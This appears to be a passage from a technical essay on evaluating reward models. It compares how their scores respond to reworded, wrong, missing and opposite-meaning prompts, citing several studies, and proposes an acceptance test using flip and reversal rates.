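Removing the problem preserved 71 to 93 percent of the benefit of selection. Substituting the wrong problem eliminated nearly all the benefit for the larger Skywork model, and made selection worse than no selection for both Llama models. A model that ignored the problem would have given the same result with the right problem, the wrong one, or none.

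The likely explanation is that a solution usually restates its problem. One solution in the study begins, "To determine the number of positive whole-number divisors of 196", so deleting the question removes very little information. Replacing 196 with 200 in the question makes it contradict the solution, so the scores change. Xu and colleagues show that these reward models can judge a solution fairly well without the problem, as a math teacher could, but not that the models ignore the problem when it is present.

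Removing the problem also changes the reward models' rankings more than the best-of-n results suggest. When the models ranked up to 32 solutions to each problem from the MATH500 benchmark with and without the problem, the two rankings had a correlation of at most about 0.6. Many of those solutions were presumably correct, and reordering correct solutions doesn't lower best-of-n accuracy.

Developers can test sensitivity better with a wrong prompt than with a missing one. One reason is that a missing prompt is unlike anything in the reward model's training data, so it is hard to say what the right score would be.

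### Comparing a rewording with a wrong prompt

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski measured both properties on the same responses. They took responses from HelpSteer2 and scored each one under its own prompt, under three rewordings of that prompt, under three related prompts that ask for something else, and under four unrelated prompts. A language model wrote the rewordings and the related prompts. The changes below are in standard deviations of the original scores:

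| Reward model | Average shift after rewording | Average drop, related prompt | Average drop, unrelated prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 0.18 | 2.16 | 3.16 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | 0.23 | 2.55 | 3.60 |
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-RM | 0.14 | 1.08 | 1.09 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 0.17 | 1.90 | 3.65 |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 0.20 | 2.16 | 3.25 |
| DPA-Mistral-7B | 0.12 | 1.77 | 3.37 |

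Replacing the prompt with a related one changed the score about 8 to 15 times as much as rewording it, and replacing it with an unrelated one changed the score about 8 to 28 times as much. If anything, these ratios are too low, because the rewording figures are based on the size of each change, regardless of direction, while rises and falls partly cancel in the other columns.

Tulu's results show why a developer needs both kinds of test. Tulu is the second most stable of the six models under rewording, but it also reacts least to an unrelated prompt, so part of its stability may come from giving the prompt less weight. DPA is slightly more stable than Tulu under rewording and reacts three times as strongly to an unrelated prompt.

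Replacing the prompt with the generic instruction "Please respond." gave a similar result for Tulu. For each prompt, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski compared the average score of its responses under the original wording with their average under the generic instruction. The correlation between the two was 0.81 for Tulu, 0.51 for the Qwen3-based Skywork model and 0.13 for the Llama-based one, so Tulu's averages were nearly predictable without the prompt. But DPA's correlation was 0.73 even though it reacted strongly to unrelated prompts, so a high correlation alone doesn't prove that a model's scores depend little on the prompt.

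Unrelated prompts are an easy test. Four of the six models scored 98 or 99 percent of responses higher under the original prompt than under all four unrelated ones. The test is harder when the replacement nearly matches the original. When the replacement was a narrower question contained in the original, scores fell by 0.70 to 1.29 standard deviations, and only 69 to 79 percent of responses scored higher under the original prompt. When it was a broader question that included the original, scores fell by 0.67 to 1.19 standard deviations. These drops are still about four to eight times the shift from rewording. They may be correct to be smaller than the drops for unrelated prompts, since a full answer to a question usually answers any part of it.

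Using these drops to measure sensitivity has two problems. First, some of a drop may be prompt offset, which has nothing to do with how well the response fits. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski checked this by replacing each response with the same generic reply, which should leave the original prompt with no advantage. It had none against unrelated prompts, but against related prompts it won 43 percent of the time for DPA and 47 percent for the Llama-based Skywork model, where chance is 25 percent. Part of these two models' drop for related prompts therefore comes from the prompts themselves.

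The other problem is that a standard deviation across all scores includes differences between prompts, so measuring the drop in this unit makes a model with large prompt offsets seem less sensitive than it is. In training experiments with 1.7-billion-parameter models, the drop for unrelated prompts was 2.75 standard deviations after regression on ratings and 2.00 after Bradley–Terry training, although the two kinds of model were about equally accurate on ordinary pairs. Differences between prompts made up 54 percent of the variance in the Bradley–Terry scores, but 33 percent in the regression scores. In standard deviations within prompts, the drops are about 3.4 for regression and 2.9 for Bradley–Terry, which removes roughly 40 percent of the difference.

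A large drop in score also doesn't show that a model ranks responses correctly. A reward model could subtract 3 points from anything off topic and still fail to distinguish a request for two animals from a request for three. To test whether it can, the developer needs prompts that should reverse a ranking.

### Prompts with opposite meanings

In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) ran such a test on ten reward models. They had each model score every possible one-token answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A token is a word or fragment of text that a language model handles as a unit, and each of these models has between about 128,000 and 256,000 of them. The researchers then repeated the test with "best" and "worst" in place of "greatest".

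"Greatest" and "best" mean nearly the same thing, and the scores for the two prompts were highly correlated in every model. "Best" and "worst" are opposites, so giving an answer equal scores under both prompts would be a failure. A good answer to one should usually be a bad answer to the other, and the ranking of "love" and "murder" should reverse.

The order shouldn't reverse for every token, however. Most of the vocabulary consists of things like code fragments, which are poor answers to both questions. One way to separate the two effects is to write

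r(best, y) = s(y) + v(y) and r(worst, y) = s(y) − v(y),

where s is how well y works as an answer to either question and v is how much better it suits "best". Half the sum of the two scores gives s, and half the difference gives v. For a model that ignores the prompt, v is 0 for every answer. Christian and colleagues rank tokens by similar sums and differences, and their plot of the two sets of scores looks like a funnel. Many tokens score badly on both questions, some score well on only one, and a few score well on both. The last group includes "depends" and "impossible", which are reasonable ways to avoid either question, and also "sonder", an invented word for the realization that every stranger has a life as complex as one's own.

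They also used published lists of positive and negative words to measure how steeply scores change with a word's emotional value. Under "best", the slope was steeper among positive words than among negative ones in nine of the ten models. Under "worst", the slope was steeper among negative words, but only in five of the ten. The models made finer distinctions among words that suit the question, though less reliably when the question was negative.

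Christian and colleagues compare this to framing effects in people, who attend more to good features when choosing an option and to bad features when rejecting one. They suggest that asking annotators which response is better, and never which is worse, may leave reward models less able to distinguish degrees of harm. This is plausible, but their experiment didn't vary the question put to annotators. It also used one-word answers, which are very different from the responses reward models usually score.

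A reward model can respond to changes in the prompt and still have a bias unrelated to the prompt. After allowing for emotional value, common words still scored higher than rare ones in eight models with "worst" in the prompt, five with "greatest" and two with "best". This preference persists across most changes to the prompt, so a test with reworded prompts is unlikely to reveal it.

### An acceptance test

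A developer can test both requirements at once. Each test case needs two fixed responses, a and b, and three prompts: the original x, a rewording x′ that has been checked to have the same meaning, and a changed prompt z that makes b the better response. The score of a minus the score of b, Δ, should be positive and about the same for x and x′, and negative for z.

The changed prompt should be closer to the original in its wording than the rewording is. The ocean prompts above fit this description, with "Name three" as the changed prompt. A reward model that treats similar texts as equivalent will then tend to fail, whereas an easier test might let it pass. These invented gaps show how three reward models might do:

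| Reward model | "Name two" | "Identify two" | "Name three" | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erratic | 1.0 | −0.5 | −0.9 | Fails on the rewording |
| Ignores the prompt | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | Fails on the changed meaning |
| Acceptable | 1.0 | 0.8 | −0.7 | Passes both |

The ceiling applies to the flip rate between x and x′. The floor applies to the reversal rate, the share of cases where Δ is positive under x and negative under z. A model that ignores the prompt has a reversal rate of 0, and one that ranks at random has a rate of about 25 percent. The developer should report the two rates separately, because an average would let high consistency make up for poor sensitivity.

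Suppose the developer wants at most 5 percent flips and at least 80 percent reversals, and has 400 unrelated cases. To be reasonably confident that a model meets both requirements, the developer should check that the flip rate plus two standard errors is below 5 percent and the reversal rate minus two standard errors is above 80 percent. A model with 12 flips (3 percent) and 336 reversals (84 percent) would just pass, at 4.7 and 80.3 percent.

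The size of the shifts matters too, especially for reinforcement learning. A ceiling on their absolute size is easy to evade, because halving every score also halves every shift. The ratio

average of |Δ(x) − Δ(x′)| / average of [Δ(x) − Δ(z)]

doesn't change when all the scores are rescaled. It is 0.12 for the acceptable model in the table and 0.79 for the erratic one. For the model that ignores the prompt it is 0 divided by 0, so the developer should check the reversal rate first. For comparison, the rewording shifts that Modrzejewski and Radzikowski measured were 7 to 13 percent of the drops for related prompts, though those figures use scores instead of gaps.

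The right floor depends on how well people do on the same cases. In Contrast Instructions, the researchers got only about 82 percent of their own examples right, and no reward model should have to beat careful annotators on unclear ones. It is better to have several people rank the responses under x and z, keep the cases where they agree, and set a high floor for those. Prompts like the novice's and the expert's questions about disk space belong among the changed prompts if annotators reverse their ranking, and among the rewordings if they don't. If annotators are divided, the case shouldn't count toward either rate.

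The changed prompts should range from subtle edits, such as a different number or an added "not", to a different task. Most should be subtle, because nearly every model's scores change when the new prompt is unrelated. If the developer filters responses across prompts, the test also needs a limit on how much the prompt offset changes between x and x′.

The test is most useful when run both before and after training for consistency. If the flip rate falls from 10 to 4 percent while the reversal rate stays at 84 percent, the training has worked. If the reversal rate also falls, to 70 percent, the reward model has probably become more stable by giving less weight to the prompt. The developer can then weaken the penalty or add training pairs with changed prompts, as Shen and colleagues did for their chatbot experiment, and rerun the test on cases new to the model.
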